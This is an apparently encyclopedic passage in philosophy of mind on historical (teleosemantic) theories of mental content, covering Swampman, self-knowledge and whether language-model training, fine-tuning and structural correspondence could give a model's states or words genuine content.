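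In 1996 Millikan and Neander each argued that the intuition that Swampman has beliefs is false. People in 1700 could recognise water without knowing that it is H2O, so they could naturally but wrongly think that there could be water without H2O. In the same way, people can recognise beliefs without knowing what beliefs are. If beliefs turn out to be states with a certain kind of history, Swampman has none, however much he seems to. Some biological categories also depend on history, since a creature with no parents is nobody's offspring, whatever it looks like. Neander also offered an explanation for why the intuition is so strong. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye has a history of selection, so people infer functions from intricate organisation, and this misleads them only in imaginary cases.

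The comparison with water helps only if there is some independent reason to think that history is to belief what H2O is to water. Papineau once gave the same reply as Millikan and Neander, but by 2001 he thought it too crude and allowed that Swampman might well have beliefs. On his new view, everyday thinking picks out beliefs by their role, which is roughly what causes them and what they lead people to do, and teleosemantics is a claim about which states fill that role in the actual world. Someone dying of thirst in an alien desert would drink XYZ because it fills water's role, but this doesn't show that water isn't H2O. Similarly, it would be wrong to eat swamp people because the role is what matters morally, and their states would fill it.

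Papineau accepted that teleosemantics would be false if many swamp people actually existed. The theory could perhaps set aside a few odd cases, as a chemist might set aside rare molecules of heavy water.

This reply concedes a lot, because if Swampman could have beliefs, a history of selection is not necessary for having them. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, in *A Pyrrhic Victory for Teleonomy* (2002), argued that Papineau's position collapses into a form of analytical functionalism, the view that having a belief just is being in a state with the right causal role. Peter Schulte made a related objection in 2020, which Papineau (2022) sets out and tries to answer in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*. Water is the liquid that covers 71% of the Earth, but being H2O is what makes it water, because that explains how water behaves. Similarly, the physical make-up of a brain state, rather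 than its history, seems to explain how a belief behaves, and Swampman's brain states have the same make-up.

Papineau answers that the essence of a kind has to explain why its members share certain features, but need not explain how each member works. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have keen senses, large beaks or mouths, and the ability to swoop because natural selection equipped each of them to catch insects in the air. Representational systems share features too. They typically recognise the same object under varied conditions, build complex representations from simpler ones, and adjust through conditioning. Sophisticated eyes have evolved separately dozens of times, so common ancestry can't explain the resemblance, but similar selection pressures can. Papineau concludes that this kind of selection is the essence of representation.

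That is a good reason for biologists to classify representational systems by their history, but a weaker reason to deny that a single accidental system represents anything. A bat created by lightning would still catch insects, and whether to call it a "real" aerial insectivore looks like a question about classification. Papineau concedes that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today.

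### Are there real Swampmen?

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been many actual creatures like Swampman. Suppose a random mutation gives an animal a new internal state. Some danger reliably triggers the state, which makes the animal flee, so it survives and passes the trait on to its offspring. The state has a short history of selection in the offspring, so it represents the danger there, but it has no such history in the parent and represents nothing, even though both flee from the same things in the same way. Peters points out that some creature must have been the first to have each type of representation. He replies that his argument needs only a small step from a state without content to one with content, so it holds even though evolution is gradual.

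The argument prevents defenders of teleosemantics from replying that only imaginary creatures are a problem for their theory. But it relies on a weaker intuition than the very strong one about Swampman. Swampman seems to chat with his friends, whereas Peters's mutant has one new reflex, and it isn't absurd to say that the reflex meant nothing until it had been useful. The problem is more serious for philosophers such as Dretske and Tye, who combine teleosemantics with the view that conscious experience is a kind of representation. Their view implies that the first animal to have the physical state behind a new kind of experience would not have been conscious of anything, although it behaved exactly like its conscious offspring. This makes it hard to see what difference consciousness made to the offspring's behaviour.

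People with functional tetrachromacy are born with four types of colour-sensitive cone in each eye instead of three, and can represent a wider range of colours. Porter (2019), in *Teleosemantics and Tetrachromacy*, concludes that this is a case of representation without a history of selection. A teleosemanticist could reply that a new state can inherit a function from the mechanism that produces it. In an example that Papineau takes from Millikan, a chameleon may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has ever been. The colour still has the function of matching the branch behind it, because natural selection favoured the camouflage system for matching the animal to its background. The visual system might likewise have the general function of producing states that correspond to differences in colour. This reply seems plausible for tetrachromacy, because the rest of the visual system has a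 long history, but it does not apply to Swampman, who has no older mechanisms with functions to pass on.

Swampman may be informative even if nothing like him ever exists. In *What Really Lives in the Swamp?* (accepted by *Philosophy of Science* in 2025), Richmond argues that such cases can illustrate how scientists reason, much as common experimental designs do. Swampman resembles a controlled experiment because he differs from Davidson only in history. If a neuroscientist would explain Swampman's behaviour exactly as she explains Davidson's, history is apparently not part of that explanation.

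### How to find out about a system's past

If historical theories are right, we can't determine what a system represents from its present state alone, but we may still be able to find out from its history. No examination of the photograph of Judy will show that it is a picture of her and not of her twin, Trudy. But we can ask the photographer, or find out that Trudy was abroad the week it was taken.

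A system's present state is also good evidence of its history. A system with sense organs, internal signals and well-adapted behaviour is too complicated to have arisen by chance in any realistic case, so an investigator who finds one can be confident that it has a history of selection or design, and can often guess what its parts are for. Swampman shows that this inference could fail, but only through a coincidence nobody should expect to meet.

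Biologists have several ways to check such guesses. If distantly related species that face the same problem have separately evolved the same trait, it probably spread because it helps with that problem. They can also measure selection in living populations by checking whether animals with a more pronounced version of a trait leave more offspring. DNA preserves traces of older selection. Many adults of northern European descent can digest milk because of a certain gene variant, and carriers also share an unusually long stretch of the DNA around it. Shuffling of DNA between generations gradually breaks up such stretches, so the variant must have become common quickly, as one would expect if it helped people who kept dairy animals.

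These methods can go wrong because a trait may spread by luck or as a side effect of something else, so a plausible story about its usefulness may be false. Even a perfect record of the past would not settle the dispute between Millikan and Neander over the toad.

The ancestors are usually gone, but some have been preserved. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment in which twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolve in flasks, and researchers have frozen samples every 500 generations. They can revive an ancestor, compare it with its descendants, and let it evolve again.

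Developers can document the training of a neural network even more thoroughly, by keeping the starting weights, the training data and copies of the network from many stages of training. They can also repeat the training without some of the data to see whether a particular internal state still develops, which nobody can do with the toad's ancestors. However, companies often keep their training data secret, and even a complete record of the weight changes doesn't show which of a state's effects led training to strengthen it. A language model's past is still much easier to study in principle than a toad's, but that doesn't settle whether it is the kind of past that gives states content.

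### Do people know their own thoughts?

People usually know what they think without looking for evidence, which Davidson calls *first-person authority*. They can be wrong, but nobody else knows their thoughts in this way. Externalist theories, including historical ones, seem to threaten this authority.

In Putnam's example, Oscar believes there is water in his glass, and his counterpart on Twin Earth believes there is twin water in his. Neither can notice the difference, so neither seems to know what he believes. Davidson compares this result to Descartes's scepticism in reverse: our beliefs about the world are mostly true, but we don't know what they are.

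Tyler Burge's best-known example suggests that the problem could be common. Davidson used to think that only calcium deposits could cause arthritis. On Burge's view, Davidson's beliefs about "arthritis" were still about arthritis as other English speakers understand it. Davidson objected that people would then be wrong about their own beliefs whenever they only half understood a word. In his example, he and a better-informed friend both say that Carl has arthritis. Anyone who passed this on to a doctor would need to add that Davidson had something narrower in mind, so the two men do not believe quite the same thing.

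But Davidson agreed that content depends partly on the past and did not think this threatened self-knowledge. The standard reply is that a thought about one's own thought inherits the content of the thought it is about. When Oscar thinks "I believe there is water in this glass", his concept of water has the same history as it does in the belief itself, so it concerns H2O in both cases. His twin's concept concerns XYZ in both. Each therefore describes his own belief correctly without knowing any chemistry. Davidson's earlier essay *First Person Authority* makes a similar point about language. A speaker explaining the sentence "Wagner died happy" can do no better than say that it is true if and only if Wagner died happy, but an interpreter needs evidence to know even that.

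This explains why Oscar's reports about his beliefs are true, but it doesn't enable him to tell a thought about water from a thought about twin water. If someone secretly moved him to Twin Earth, his thoughts might over many years come to be about XYZ without his noticing. Critics say that he would then not know what he was thinking, because he couldn't tell the two thoughts apart. That standard seems too strict, since people can know that there is a cat on the sofa even if they couldn't tell it from a perfect robot cat.

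A stranger consequence concerns what Davidson can know about his own origins. Suppose he knows without evidence that he is thinking, and knows that thinking requires a past. He can then deduce, without investigating his past, that lightning did not create him a minute ago. This seems too easy a way to learn a fact about his history. A teleosemanticist can answer that the deduction relies on a theory of the nature of thought that itself needs empirical support.

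A system's reports about its own beliefs don't help if we don't already know whether it has thoughts. Swampman would also say he believed this was his house, but on a historical theory neither his statement nor the state it reports would have content. A chatbot's statements about its own beliefs raise the same problem, because they can inherit content only from states that already have it.

### Functions without history

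Another way to deal with Swampman is to keep the idea that content depends on functions but define functions without reference to the past. Robert Cummins defined functions this way in 1975. On his theory, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some complex activity of the system that we are analysing. Such functions are comparatively easy to study. But it is unclear why a damaged part that no longer makes its contribution should still have the function, which makes error hard to explain. Some defenders reply that abnormal functioning is statistically unusual functioning. That fits badly with functions that usually go unfulfilled, such as a sperm's function of fertilising an egg.

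On Bence Nanay's theory, a trait can fail to perform its function. Roughly, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Nanay applies this to the representations that guide action most directly. If indicating something would contribute to the organism's fitness, then that is what the state represents. Swampman's heart would therefore have a function from the start, and some of his brain states would have content. Researchers could study these functions in living organisms without reconstructing the past. They would still need to look beyond the brain, because what would help an organism depends on its surroundings.

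That dependence has odd results, one of which Peters describes while criticising a similar proposal by Tye. In Peters's example, a creature flees from harmless slithering animals. Fleeing only wastes energy, so the state that causes it presumably doesn't represent the animals. Then the animals catch a disease that would kill the creature. Fleeing is now useful, and the state comes to represent them, although nothing about the creature or its behaviour has changed. Nanay's definition seems to have the same consequence.

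Nanay's definition also makes it harder to answer the objection about crows that critics raised against Millikan. Replying that toads' visual systems are not sensitive to crows doesn't work, because the definition concerns what *would* help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Nanay's theory of functions has drawn heavy criticism, including from Marc Artiga.

In Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini's 2017 theory, a trait's function is an actual, regular contribution to one of an organism's biological goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. In 2020 Piccinini used the theory to explain the content of sensory states. For example, a sensory state represents that food is present if whatever produces the state has the function of making it carry that information, and the state can guide the animal towards food. Biologists could gather much of the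 evidence from living toads. A damaged organ could still have a function, because the same organ regularly helps other members of the population. But Maley and Piccinini allow that the relevant population may extend into the past, so their theory doesn't remove history altogether. It is also unclear which population Swampman would belong to.

In 2016 Papineau argued that nothing is gained by leaving history out of a definition of representation. He compared this to defining "watch" without mentioning design. The definition would still cover the same objects, because every actual watch had a designer, and anyone who wants to understand how a watch works has to consider what its maker meant the parts to do. He thinks the same is true of representation, since every actual system that represents anything has a history of selection. The argument is fair for ordinary animals, for which the rival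 definitions mostly agree. It is much less persuasive for a new kind of system that behaves as though it represents things but has a history unlike any animal's.

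## Does training give a language model the right kind of history?

Training gives a language model a history by shaping its weights through a huge number of small changes. On a historical theory, that history could give the model's internal states content, but only if training is a form of selection and selects for the right things. If training favoured those states only for predicting words, they might represent only words.

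### Is training a form of selection?

Natural selection starts with variation. Suppose some of a toad's ancestors snapped at beetles and others ignored them. Those that snapped ate better and left more offspring, so the tendency to snap spread. Its function is to feed toads because that is why it spread.

Training usually adjusts a network's weights by *gradient descent*. For each weight, the algorithm calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and changes the weight in that direction.

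An invented network shows how this can preserve a useful internal state. The network reads a short text about someone leaving the house and predicts whether the next word is "umbrella" or "sunglasses". Unit A has the value 1 if the text describes rain and −1 if it describes sunshine. Unit B has the value 1 if the text has an even number of words and −1 if the number is odd. Each unit connects to the output with a starting weight of 0.2. The network multiplies each unit's value by its weight, adds the results to get *z*, and gives "umbrella" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training then changes each weight by 0.5 × (target − probability) × the unit's value, where the target is 1 if the next word was "umbrella" and 0 if it was "sunglasses".

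| Text | Actual next word | Probability given to "umbrella" | A's weight afterwards | B's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, even | umbrella | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sun, even | sunglasses | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Rain, odd | umbrella | 0.62 | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| Sun, odd | sunglasses | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

On the first text both units favoured "umbrella", which was right, so both weights rose by 0.5 × (1 − 0.60) × 1, or 0.20. On the second text B favoured "umbrella" but A favoured "sunglasses", which was right, so A's weight rose and B's fell. After four texts the network relies on A more than eight times as much as on B. In a real network the algorithm would also adjust the weights that determine A's value, which could make A a better detector of rain. Many developers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so connections that don't help tend to weaken.

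Training, like natural selection, preserves some features because they are useful. But toads form a population and reproduce, whereas training changes a single network, and nothing in the network has offspring. Gradient descent also calculates which changes would help before making them, while mutations occur whether or not they would help.

The lack of offspring may not matter. The philosopher Justin Garson argues that things can also acquire functions through *differential retention*, in which some members of a population last longer than others because of what they do. One of his examples is the brain, which forms many connections between neurons and keeps only some. Garson requires the members to affect one another's chances of lasting. Without this requirement, hard rocks on a beach would have the function of being hard, because they outlast soft ones. The connections in the invented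 network seem to meet the requirement, because the better A predicts the next word, the less error remains to strengthen any other connection.

It also seems not to matter that gradient descent calculates its changes, because a selected-effect function depends on why a trait persisted, not how it first appeared. If a breeder designed a gene that helped cows digest grass, and the gene spread because it did so, that would be its function. Some fine-tuning is closer to natural selection anyway. The model produces several answers to a question, people or a program score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

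A theory on which only evolution creates functions would still exclude training, but it would also exclude human learning. If learning can create functions, training presumably can too. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) denies that training connects a language model's states to the world, but even he accepts that training is a genuine form of selection and questions only what it selects for. In the invented network, A's state might mean that it is raining, or only that the text contains words like "drizzle" and "puddle", since a state that tracked those words could have predicted the next word just as well.

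### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where looking up one string of symbols would only lead to other strings. He asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean something by themselves, and called this the *symbol grounding problem*. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask the same question about language models, which work with *vectors* (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. If a model has only received text, how could one of its vectors be about dogs, and not just about the word "dog"?

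Researchers use "grounding" for several different things. Linking the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog is one of them, and linking it to a database of facts about dogs is another. But both link one representation to another, and leave open how either is connected to dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for what they call *referential grounding*, which connects a representation to the thing it represents. Drawing on theories such as Millikan's, Neander's and Shea's, they set two main conditions:

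1. The state carries information about the thing, through some chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state for carrying that information.

The system must also use the information. They do not claim that a model that meets these conditions understands language or has a mind.

### Is contact through text enough?

The best-known argument that text is not enough is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *octopus test* of 2020. As Coelho Mollo and Millière retell it, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the underwater cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Even if neither of them notices, the octopus does not seem to mean anything by its signal for "coconut", because it has only connected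 that signal with other signals.

Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually give itself away, for example when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop this part of the story, since language models often answer such questions plausibly. The question then is whether the octopus's signals would mean anything if it never made a mistake.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that models learn from text by people who do deal with coconuts. The world affects what people write, so patterns in text carry information about the world. Even word order carries some, because people tend to mention events in the order they happened. The causal chain is indirect, but so are many human ones. Most people have never come across enriched uranium, yet they can think about it. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about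 quarks, which people learn about from books, diagrams and other people. They concede that models differ substantially from the biological case because they depend entirely on such chains.

Cojocariu thinks that difference is decisive. A child has seen, heard and touched cats before learning the word "cat", and the word attaches to that experience. He argues that the experience doesn't get into the text when people write about cats, so a model can't acquire it by reading. On this view, testimony can extend contact with the world only for someone who already has it. Teleosemantics doesn't explicitly require direct contact, but Cojocariu thinks the theory has always assumed it, and that nobody noticed because every animal has it.

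He also points out that a frog's detector stops firing when the fly is gone, whereas a model's weights stay the same when a fire goes out. He imagines settlers taking an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their use of the word "outside" soon changes, because the air outside would kill them, but the model still produces advice to step outside for fresh air. It will keep doing so until someone trains it on text by people living on Mars.

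This example shows that the model is out of date, but not that its states lack content. On Millikan's theory, if a toad were moved to a laboratory full of metal pellets, its cell would still mean "food". Defenders of a historical theory can likewise say that the model gives bad advice on Mars because its states still represent conditions on Earth. Some of a model's states also change after training. Its activations depend on the prompt, so they can carry information about this morning's weather if the prompt includes a report of it.

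The information condition is easy to meet, because every effect carries some information about its causes. Even the octopus meets it, since the islanders' messages depend partly on where they have found coconuts. Selection therefore has to account for most of the difference between states that have content and states that merely carry information. Suppose the islanders threw the octopus a fish whenever its advice led them to coconuts, and it gradually learned which signals brought fish. Some of its internal states would then persist because they corresponded to where the coconuts were. Saying that those states are about coconuts is much less strange, although the octopus still learns about coconuts only through the cable.

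### What does predicting text select for?

The original octopus gets no fish, and a language model gets no comparable reward during *pretraining*, the long first stage of training in which it learns to predict the next token. In 2021 Patrick Butlin argued that a model trained only in this way cannot represent things like skin or rashes, because predicting words is a task entirely within language. GPT-3, one such model, could answer many trivia questions correctly, but Butlin thought this showed only that it represented which sentences were common, and he expected it to repeat common misconceptions. He thought chatbots with a job outside language, such as diagnosing illnesses, were more likely to represent such things.

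In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) defends Butlin's original argument, though he reports that Butlin has since changed his position. Grindrod imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words stand for nothing. The model would presumably learn to predict this language well, so prediction does not require states that represent the world. On a historical theory, though, this doesn't prove that a model of English has no such states. Two toads with the same kind of brain cell could represent different things if their ancestors ate different things, and two models could likewise differ if one learned from text about the world and the other from meaningless text.

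Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on prediction alone may sometimes select for states that represent the world. There are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations, so a network can predict text more efficiently by tracking, for example, whether it is raining than by memorising every sentence about rain. They are more tentative about this argument than about their argument from fine-tuning, and expect it to apply only in limited domains. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned from lists of moves to track the pieces on a board.

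Texts are often untrue, which is a difficulty for the argument. If it is raining in a novel, the next word may well be "umbrella" whatever the weather was when the author wrote it. A state that tracks the weather in the text will therefore predict the next word better than one that tracks the actual weather. If most texts on the subject repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model that predicted the truth would make more errors than one that predicted the myth. In accurate records of a board game, the text and the board always agree. This makes games the most favourable case for Coelho Mollo and Millière, but it also means games can't show whether training selected a state for tracking the board or for tracking what the record implies about it.

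*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, concludes that pretrained models represent only *co-occurrence statistics*, which are facts about which words appear together. This conclusion may be too narrow. On both Millikan's and Neander's theories, a toad's state represents something beyond the patterns of light on its retina. A model might similarly use word patterns to track the situation a text describes. If so, when it processes a story about a wet afternoon, its state would represent that it is raining in the story, which is more than a fact about words but not yet a representation of real weather.

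### What does fine-tuning select for?

During fine-tuning, developers can reward a model for being right. Suppose a pretrained model sometimes gives Sydney as the capital of Australia and sometimes Canberra. Human raters prefer Canberra, and an algorithm changes the weights to make that answer more likely. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this kind of training selects internal states for carrying information about the world, because that information makes the answers accurate. Such a state therefore has the function of carrying this information, and it misrepresents the world when it fails to do so. A model that often makes things up could still have such states, since a state can have a function and fail to perform it. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict this conclusion to subjects on which the raters rewarded accuracy.

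Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning should decide whether a model's states have content, because it adds relatively little to what models can do, and models produced impressive text before anyone fine-tuned them. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that content and impressive performance are separate matters, since many simple organisms have states with content and do nothing impressive. This seems right. Functions can also change, as they did when the penguin's wing became a flipper, so fine-tuning could give a new function to a state that first developed during pretraining.

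A more serious objection is that the raters reward what they believe, whether or not it is true. In the octopus story, this is like throwing the octopus a fish whenever a message sounds right, instead of whenever someone finds a coconut. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuned models represent human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in the raters' judgements. Cojocariu similarly argues that the model gets its connection to the world from the raters.

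Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers and are wrong about 30. A state that always tracked the facts would earn a reward 970 times, while a state that tracked the raters' beliefs would earn one all 1,000 times. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, training has rewarded the model for misrepresenting the world in those 30 cases. If the model's states instead represent human beliefs, they were correct in all 1,000 cases.

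But people also learn from the judgements of others. A parent who corrects a child for calling a fox a dog relies on their own beliefs about the two animals, but nobody concludes that the child's concept is about those beliefs. Shepherds have long bred from the dogs they judged best at herding, yet the dogs perceive sheep, not shepherds' opinions. Cojocariu could fairly reply that the child has seen dogs and the sheepdog has seen sheep, but then the objection about raters depends on his earlier claim that contact through text is not enough.

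Some training relies on automatic tests instead of raters. Developers reward models for writing programs that pass the tests, and whether a program passes does not depend on what anyone believes. Such training gives a better reason to think that a model's states represent facts about programs, though not facts about cats or coconuts. Robots may provide a wider range of cases. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from combinations of images, language and records of action. Some of these systems' internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that work.

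A camera or a robot body would not be enough without the right training. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt, for example, that an earlier system called CLIP represents the things in its images, because its developers trained it only to match images with captions. They also don't expect a trained system's contents always to correspond to human concepts. A model might track a feature of the world that helps it earn rewards but has no word in any human language.

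Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory has a Swampman-like consequence for language models. Suppose a new model's random starting weights happened to be identical to those of a fully trained model. The two would respond to every prompt in the same way, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say the new model's states would represent nothing until it had some training of its own. They also imagine a model that, by luck, reaches through pretraining alone the same weights that another model needed fine-tuning to reach. The lucky model would lack whatever content fine-tuning had given the other. Anyone who thinks Swampman has beliefs will probably find these results hard to accept too.

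### Do a model's words refer to anything?

Even if none of a language model's internal states represents anything, its words might still refer to things, as an encyclopedia's do.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks are not about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. But suppose a student called Luke reads the same sentence in a very short article, his only source of information about Peano, and sends it in a text message. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but Luke has still said something about Peano. The history of the name connects his message to Peano, running from Peano through many earlier speakers and writers to the article. The names in a model's training text have similar histories, so the model's word "Peano" could also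 refer to Peano, provided that the model counts as a member of the linguistic community that uses the name.

Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether training gives a language model the right kind of history, but they compare the model to Izzy, an imaginary person who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the world is text on a screen. If Izzy learned to write messages competently, most people would presumably accept that his words referred to things. The comparison shows that isolation from the world need not prevent reference. It is less helpful for deciding whether a model belongs to the community of speakers, because people may accept Izzy's words only because they assume that a human being means something by them.

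The idea that names get their reference from such histories owes much to Saul Kripke. He added that a speaker must intend to use a name as others have used it, so someone who names a pet aardvark Napoleon is not talking about the emperor. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) uses a causal theory of this kind to argue that names in a model's output have their usual reference, and suggests that the argument extends to words for kinds of things. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025) calls this strategy needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative based on J. L. Austin's work on what people do with words. Koch's *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025) defends the causal account against Green. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that names in a model's output belong to the chains Kripke described, but holds that the output can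 still be true or false. As its subtitle indicates, it appeals instead to the intentions behind the model's design.

Another approach compares a model to a copying machine. A photocopy of a book has meaning because the book does. Language models produce new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that new text can also derive its meaning from the human text it is based on. Jessica Pepp has defended a similar comparison. This approach has more difficulty with a model that invents a name for something nobody has named before, because the name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference. Lederman and Mahowald call this the *novel reference problem*. One possible solution is that the model intends the name to refer to that thing, but the comparison with a copying machine was meant to avoid attributing intentions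 to models.

Grindrod thinks that philosophers have been wrong to apply theories of mental content, because whether a language model uses words meaningfully is a question about language rather than thought. He instead applies two theories of linguistic meaning. In one of them, Gareth Evans distinguishes the *producers* of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing and can add information about it, from its *consumers*, who only use information that others have supplied. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" but can still use it to talk about Aristotle. In Grindrod's adaptation of the theory, a language model is a consumer of every name it uses.

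His other theory is Millikan's account of language, on which words have functions because speakers and hearers keep repeating them for their effects. A word's meaning then depends on why someone or something reproduced it, not on an accompanying thought. An ant that traces the word "Rome" does so by coincidence, whereas a language model produces the word because training made the model sensitive to how people have used it. On this account, the model's outputs are meaningful even if it has no intentional states.

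Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have no meaning without a speaker's intentions. In their example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners, who can see what it is, take her to mean the equipment, but what she said seems to be false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that every word needs such an intention, because any string of letters could have meant many different things. They allow that the intentions can be unconscious or implicit, but deny that language models have even implicit ones. They conclude that readers only pretend that a model's words have meaning, much as they might read a sentence into an ant's tracks.

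They also reject the comparison with photocopiers. A photocopy has a meaning only because the machine preserves the meaning of the original, and they do not think a language model does this. If English words had the same grammar and patterns of use but wildly different meanings, the model would learn the same weights and produce the same text, so its outputs are not sensitive to meaning. Someone who accepts Putnam's Twin Earth argument can answer that we should expect this, since Oscar and his twin are also alike inside, even though they mean different things by "water".

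They deny that models have intentions partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about the animal or the piece of sports equipment. That is true only when the word first enters the network, since the layers then adjust its vector to the surrounding words. Another argument is that nothing in a model's vectors indicates that they represent language rather than, say, amino acids. But nothing in a neuron's firing indicates what it represents either, and most theories of content don't require it to.

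These replies don't show that a model has intentions. A state that distinguishes the two senses of "bat" might be part of an intention to talk about an animal, or it might only help the model choose the next word. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that words need intentions to have meaning, we can't know whether a model's words mean anything until we know whether it has intentional states, but on Grindrod's view its words are meaningful either way.

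## Can internal structure give a state content?

Historical theories imply that two internally identical systems can represent different things. Structural theories start instead from the current relations among a system's internal states. The usual comparison is with a map. On a map of Britain, the dots for Edinburgh, York and London are ordered from top to bottom, as the cities are from north to south. The dots don't look like cities, but the relations among the dots match relations among the cities.

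Philosophers call such a match a *structural correspondence*. In the simplest case, take a set of internal states with a relation R among them, and a set of things in the world with a relation S among them. Let f be a mapping that assigns one of the things to each state. Then f is a structural correspondence if, for any two states x and y:

x R y if and only if f(x) S f(y)

For the map, R is "is above" and S is "is north of". The two relations need not be alike. In a brain, R might be how strongly two cells excite each other, and S might be how close two places are.

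### Why correspondence is too easy to find

The mathematician Max Newman raised the main difficulty in 1928, in a reply to Bertrand Russell. Suppose there are a red, a blue and a green mug on a desk, and we pair the red mug with York, the blue one with London and the green one with Edinburgh. We then define a relation, "zorping", by listing its cases: green zorps red, green zorps blue, red zorps blue, and nothing else zorps anything. One mug zorps another exactly when the first mug's city is north of the second's. The mugs therefore correspond structurally to the three cities, although they have nothing to do with Britain.

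The trick works for all six ways of pairing the mugs with the cities, and for three sisters and the relation "is older than". For any structure we choose, a collection with enough members has some relation among them that fits it. A brain or a neural network has a huge number of parts, so it would represent almost everything if correspondence were enough for representation.

Excluding made-up relations like zorping would not be enough, because the left-to-right order of the mugs is a real relation and it matches any three things that come in an order. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, borrows a similar example from Nicholas Shea. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to match some pattern in their owner's surroundings, but nobody would conclude that the shades represent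 that pattern.

### How a rat could use a map

Shea's remedy is to count only the correspondences that a system *exploits*. Williams divides this into two requirements. The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relation, which rules out the shades of neurons because nothing in the brain responds to them. The system's success at some task must also depend on how well the internal relation matches the relation in the world. This rules out a chance match between activity in a frog's brain and the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, because the asteroids don't affect how well the frog does.

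The best-known candidate for an exploited correspondence is in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Its *place cells* each fire most when the animal is in a particular familiar location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other strongly, so the connections between cells correspond to the layout of the places.

In an invented maze, a rat could use this to choose between two routes from its nest to some food, a short one through room A and a longer one through rooms B and C. While the rat sits in its nest, activity starts at the cell for the food and spreads from cell to cell. It reaches the cell for the nest in two steps through A's cell, but would take three through the cells for B and C, so the rat sets off for A. Several models of route planning in mammals work roughly like this. If someone blocked the passage between A and the food overnight,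 the connection between their cells would remain and the rat would walk into a dead end. Its internal map would have misrepresented the maze, and that would explain its mistake.

Recordings from rats support part of this picture. While a rat is standing still, its place cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence that follows a route through the places they stand for, which neuroscientists call *replay*. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported an experiment with four rats in a two-metre-square arena containing 36 small wells. A rat first searched for chocolate in an unpredictable well, then could get more by returning to a "home" well whose position it had learned. The researchers recorded from up to 250 hippocampal cells at once. Before a rat headed home, the sequences tended to trace a path from its current position to the home well. They also predicted the path it then took, even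 when it had not made that journey before.

This is good evidence that the sequences are related to planning. It doesn't show that the rat succeeds *because* the sequences match the arena, since both the sequences and the rat's choice of path could result from some other process. A stronger test would be to distort the sequences and check whether the rat goes wrong in the corresponding direction.

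Exploiting a correspondence means using it to succeed at something, so structural theorists who appeal to exploitation have to explain what counts as success, a question they might have hoped to avoid. On Shea's theory, that depends mostly on the system's history. A structural theorist who thinks that Swampman could represent the way to Davidson's house needs another standard, such as what would help Swampman now.

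### Meaning as a role in reasoning

*Conceptual role semantics* also explains content by relations among internal states, but it starts from the relations involved in thinking. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, defines an expression's conceptual role as its causal role in reasoning and deliberation and, more generally, in how it combines with others to mediate between sensory inputs and behavioural outputs.

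Suppose someone has an internal sentence meaning "If Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal". On this theory, the symbol for "if" gets its meaning from how such sentences affect the person's thinking. Together with "Felix is a cat", the sentence tends to produce "Felix is an animal". Together with "Felix is not an animal", it tends to produce "Felix is not a cat". And when the person wonders whether Felix is an animal, it prompts them to check whether he is a cat. Scientific terms also fit the theory well. Students learn "force", "mass" and "acceleration" together, by using them to solve problems, rather than from separate definitions.

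Block thinks conceptual role is only part of meaning. He imagines that his trousers are on fire and he is standing by a swimming pool, while his double on Twin Earth is in the same trouble beside a pool of XYZ. Both jump in, seemingly for the same reason, although one is thinking about water and the other about twin water. Block therefore proposes a *two-factor* theory. The two men share conceptual role, which is entirely inside the head. A second factor, perhaps a causal theory of reference, connects each man's thought to the liquid on his own planet.

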